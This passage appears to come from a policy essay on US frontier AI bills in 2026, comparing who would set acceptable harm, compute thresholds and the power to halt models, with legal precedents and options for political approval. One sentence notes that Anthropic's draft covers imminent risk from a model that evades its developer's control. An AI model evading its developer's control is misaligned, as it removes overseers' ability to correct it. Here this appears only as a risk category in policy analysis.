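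This remedy doesn't help with a danger that nobody tests, because there are no results to publish. Elected governments should probably set the main list of dangers, as the British and American governments did in 2025. But if the institute could add a danger on its own initiative and publish its reasons, much as the EU's panel can send an alert, a minister could not hide a risk by leaving it off the list.

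## Who would make the value choices under current proposals

If a testing institute has no binding authority, someone else must choose how much harm to accept. By December 2026, American legislators and AI company leaders had made at least seven proposals about who that should be, none of which had become law.

The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the chances of some of these proposals. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. But bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any that pass, which Congress could override only with two-thirds of both houses. Any AI law will therefore need Republican support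 for some time.

| Proposal | Who sets the acceptable harm | Who sets the technical trigger | Who can halt a model | How elected institutions can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress for superintelligence, a new department for other models | Congress at $10^{25}$ operations, which the department's secretary adjusts yearly | The department | A new law, or a new secretary |
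| FRONTIER Act | Congress gives a formula, and private verifiers and officials apply it | Congress at $10^{26}$, which officials may only raise. Developers choose capability triggers within minimum rules | The Commerce Secretary | A new law, or a new secretary |
| Senate draft | Whoever interprets a "duty of care" | Probably the officials who can block models | The federal government | A new law |
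| Anthropic's AEGIS Act | Congress sets the size of the harm, and a judge decides whether it is imminent | Developers and paid evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A new law, or a new secretary who asks more or less often |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, unless a law does | The body's experts | Officials, if a law makes the standards binding | By giving the standards legal force or withholding it |
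| OpenAI's blueprint | The companies | The companies, with advice from a federal center | The companies | A new law |
| Khanna's independent agency | Congress in general terms, the agency in detail | The agency | The agency, if Congress gives it the power | A new law, or new agency heads |

### What Congress would decide itself

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence by statute. Developers of other advanced models would have to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need its approval to deploy a model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations could carry 20 years in prison.

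The department would still have much to decide, because the ban depends on a definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that predates the bill, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they unveiled in September covers AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A model that equals people at 40 kinds of task out of 100 might meet the older definition but not the newer one. Both definitions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. The department's evaluators would choose which tasks to count and how to score them, and in a close case those choices could settle whether the ban applies.

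The pause also depends on the department. A secretary who wanted development to resume could quickly write lenient rules, while one who opposed it could take years. The secretary would also adjust the compute threshold every year, which is another value choice. An expert advisory board would give independent advice but would not decide.

The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of passing because a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, introduced it together on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophe as California's SB 53.

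This is more precise than "adequate protection" in nuclear law, but the result depends heavily on which benefits the assessor counts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe that would cost \$10 trillion, so the expected loss is \$10 billion a year. If the assessor counts only the \$6 billion that customers pay for the model, it fails. If the assessor adds \$20 billion for expected medical discoveries, it passes. Unlike a fixed risk limit, the formula also allows more danger as benefits grow. With benefits of \$26 billion, the chance of that catastrophe could be as high as 0.26 per cent a year, and doubling the benefits would double the permitted risk.

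Most of the people applying the formula would work in the private sector. A developer that, over three years, earns more than \$5 billion and spends at least \$10 billion on AI would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards meet the standard. Smaller developers would have lighter duties.

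Congress would set the compute threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, and an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise it but not lower it. The Under Secretary must take better algorithms into account, and these are usually a reason to lower a threshold, but lowering it would take a new law. A rule could instead let experts tighten a limit at once and require a vote to loosen it. Barring the agency from lowering the threshold has a democratic defence, since the agency could not extend its own reach to more companies. But if more efficient training makes models below the threshold dangerous, the law would not cover them until Congress acts.

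Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, uses the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage) but covers fewer causes. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither text gives a probability at which a risk becomes imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, calls the AEGIS Act an early, private draft.

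Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws. Gold expected senators to introduce a bill in mid-September (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026), but it was still a draft in October.

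A duty of care normally requires reasonable precautions. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is due when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. That resembles the FRONTIER formula, but in ordinary negligence cases a judge or jury does the weighing after someone has suffered harm. That would be too late for a catastrophe, so the officials who can block a model beforehand would make most of the value choices, unless the senators write down how much harm is acceptable.

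### Who can stop a model, and how fast

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model on a preliminary judgement that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. Courts can review final orders but can hear only constitutional claims against provisional orders. Under Anthropic's draft, the department must persuade a federal judge in Washington before it can stop a model.

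The order of these steps determines who bears the cost of a mistake. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and acting first on a false alarm halts a harmless model for 40 days at a loss of \$50 million a day, or \$2 billion. The expected cost of acting first is then 0.9 × \$2 billion, or \$1.8 billion per alarm. Waiting two weeks for a judge who always decides correctly avoids that loss, but a real danger may strike in the meantime. If the chance of that is 20 per cent and the damage would be \$100 billion, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × 0.2 × \$100 billion, or \$2 billion per alarm. If the damage would be \$10 billion, the expected cost of waiting falls to \$0.2 billion. The FRONTIER procedure therefore suits very large dangers and Anthropic's suits smaller ones, although both drafts cover dangers from \$1 billion up.

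Anthropic has its own reasons for wanting a judge to rule on suspensions. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make the company suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's draft would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce could do so only through the court. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that binds even the president, but it covers only actions against imminent catastrophic risk. These clauses protect companies from a government that dislikes them, but they also remove powers the government could use if the new procedure proved too slow.

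Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. He seems right about the power to halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an order within hours, while under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would decide whether to ask a court for one.

Both bills leave the first decision to a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. This satisfies people who want an unbroken chain from voters to rule-makers, but it does little for credible commitment. Trump has said that his government will "only encourage superintelligence", so his appointee may never issue an order. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to reply. Congress receives a copy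 of every order within three days and a report twice a year, but the Secretary does not have to tell it about referrals that led to no order. State attorneys general, most of whom voters elect, can opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and referrals, which would make inaction harder to hide.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws it would override. This may change. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, which would let state legislatures demand more of developers than Congress does. They say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

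### Company proposals and an independent agency

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would have a federal center advise on frontier models but give it no power to block them. The company would still decide how much risk is acceptable, as it did when it released Astra. Published advice could still put pressure on a company, as an alert from the EU's scientific panel does on the Commission. But if the center's advice is confidential, voters will not know if a company ignores it.

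Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. The body might attract experts whom a government could not afford, and it could update its standards quickly. But companies would pay for the organisation that decides what counts as safe, an arrangement that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to prevent. A law could require a fixed levy, so that no company could withdraw its money after an unwelcome decision.

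Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has called for an independent agency. Of the seven proposals, his is the closest to the body in the delegation argument. But under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the agency's heads if it regulated companies, so it would lack the insulation the argument relies on.

A Democratic Congress may favour a larger government role. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that include federal testing. Government testers would reduce the need for private ones, but they would still need a standard to test against.

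### Whether private regulators can hold public authority

Licensed verifiers, paid evaluators and an industry-funded body all face the objection that they have no right to exercise power over others, because nobody elected them and no elected official directs them. American courts have long taken a version of this objection seriously. In 1935 Congress let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours that bound the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). It called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the private parties could use the power against their competitors.

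The US Supreme Court accepts private help when a public body makes the final decision. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it allowed coal producers to propose prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it let a private company calculate contributions to a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission supervised it.

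Supporters of verifiers can reply that the FRONTIER Act gives them no power to halt a model, since they only report and the Secretary decides. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification, argues that the bill sets one public standard and lets the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails. It also argues that no legislature can write a fixed test for a technology that changes this fast. Both points are reasonable, and a verifier is easier to defend than a company that judges itself.

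These replies work better for measurement than for the choice of acceptable harm. In the example above, two honest verifiers disagree only about which benefits count, and the developer may hire either one. The Under Secretary must approve each verifier's methods, but the bill does not say whether all verifiers must count benefits the same way. If the methods differ, a private organisation has in effect decided how much danger the public accepts in return for the model. Congress could prevent this by stating which benefits and whose deaths count.

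The sanctions for careless verifiers are also weak. The FRONTIER Act makes them immune from suits over a catastrophe, except where a victim can show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Most firms might refuse the work without some immunity, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the immunity leaves the loss of a licence as the main threat, and officials would have to notice bad work before they could revoke one. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. The agency could have taken that authority back, but it did not fully understand the flight-control system that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

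A better precedent for Hassabis's proposal is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the authority probably could not expel a firm before the commission had a chance to review the decision. A similar AI body could draft standards and test models, while a public agency approved the standards and ordered any halt. The agency would need enough experts of its own to be able to disagree with the industry's experts.

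### Ways of adding political authorization

Any of these proposals could include a step at which elected politicians or citizens approve the value choices. The simplest would be a remit, published each year, in which the Commerce Secretary tells verifiers which benefits to count and how much weight to give a small chance of many deaths. The British Treasury's letter to the Bank of England shows that this can work for decades. Its known weakness is that the letter becomes routine while the Bank still decides much of the trade-off between prices and jobs. The letter is also written by a minister, so the legislature has no vote on it.

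A legislative veto would let Congress cancel an AI threshold. Congress once let either house cancel agency decisions alone, but the Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can cancel a new rule by simple majorities, but the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. Congress used the act successfully once before 2017 and then 16 times in 2017 and 2018, mostly against rules from the previous president's last months, since presidents rarely agree to cancel their own officials' rules. The act also forbids an agency to issue a substantially similar rule, so if Congress cancelled a weak AI threshold, officials might be unable to replace it with a slightly stricter one.

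S. 2938, an AI bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress, covers systems above $10^{26}$ operations and lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, the new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it. The existing threshold would therefore stay in force unless Congress approved a new one, which is safe if the threshold is too low and dangerous if it is too high.

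An expiry date forces a legislature to decide whether to renew an agency or a law. Since 1977, Texas has given most state agencies a date on which they close unless the legislature renews them, and it has abolished dozens. But a deadline also gives leverage to anyone willing to let an agency close. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to keep the state's medical licensing board open because he wanted a special session on a law about which toilets transgender people could use, and he got one. The FRONTIER Act's 45- and 90-day limits are similar to expiry dates, but the same Secretary can issue the next order. The package it came from would override some state laws for only three years unless Congress renewed the clause (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for its own override of state laws or its risk standard.

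An override with reasons suits decisions about a single model. In 2016 Sigmar Gabriel, then Germany's economics minister, overruled the Cartel Office and let two supermarket chains, Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann, merge, citing jobs. The head of the commission that had advised against the merger resigned in protest, and a court suspended the permission, partly because Gabriel's private talks with the parties raised doubts about his impartiality. The procedure exposed a political decision to scrutiny, as it should, but it also lets companies concentrate their lobbying on one person, and AI companies have far more money for this than German supermarkets.

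Citizens' assemblies bring in people who do not need campaign money. In 2016 Ireland chose 99 citizens at random to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. They recommended removing it, a parliamentary committee largely agreed, and in 2018 voters did so by 66 per cent to 34. An assembly could consider whether a very useful model justifies a small chance of disaster without seeing secret test results. But politicians choose the assembly's question and can reject its recommendations. After a French assembly of 150 people proposed climate measures in 2020, the government weakened or rejected many of them, although President Macron had promised to forward nearly all of them unchanged.

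These methods also have different results when politicians do nothing, which matters in a Congress that has yet to pass any frontier AI law.

| Method | Who has to act | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly remit | A minister | Last year's remit stands |
| Legislative veto | Both houses, and usually the president | The officials' new rule takes effect |
| Required approval | Both houses, and usually the president | The old rule stays |
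| Expiry date | The legislature | The rule or the agency ends |
| Override with reasons | A minister | The experts' decision stands |
| Citizens' assembly | Legislators or voters, after the assembly reports | Nothing changes |

For a drafter who fears that a deadlocked Congress will leave dangerous models unregulated, it would be safer to put an expiry date on the power to loosen the safety rules than on the rules themselves. A secretary who wanted to keep raising the compute threshold would then have to go back to Congress for permission.
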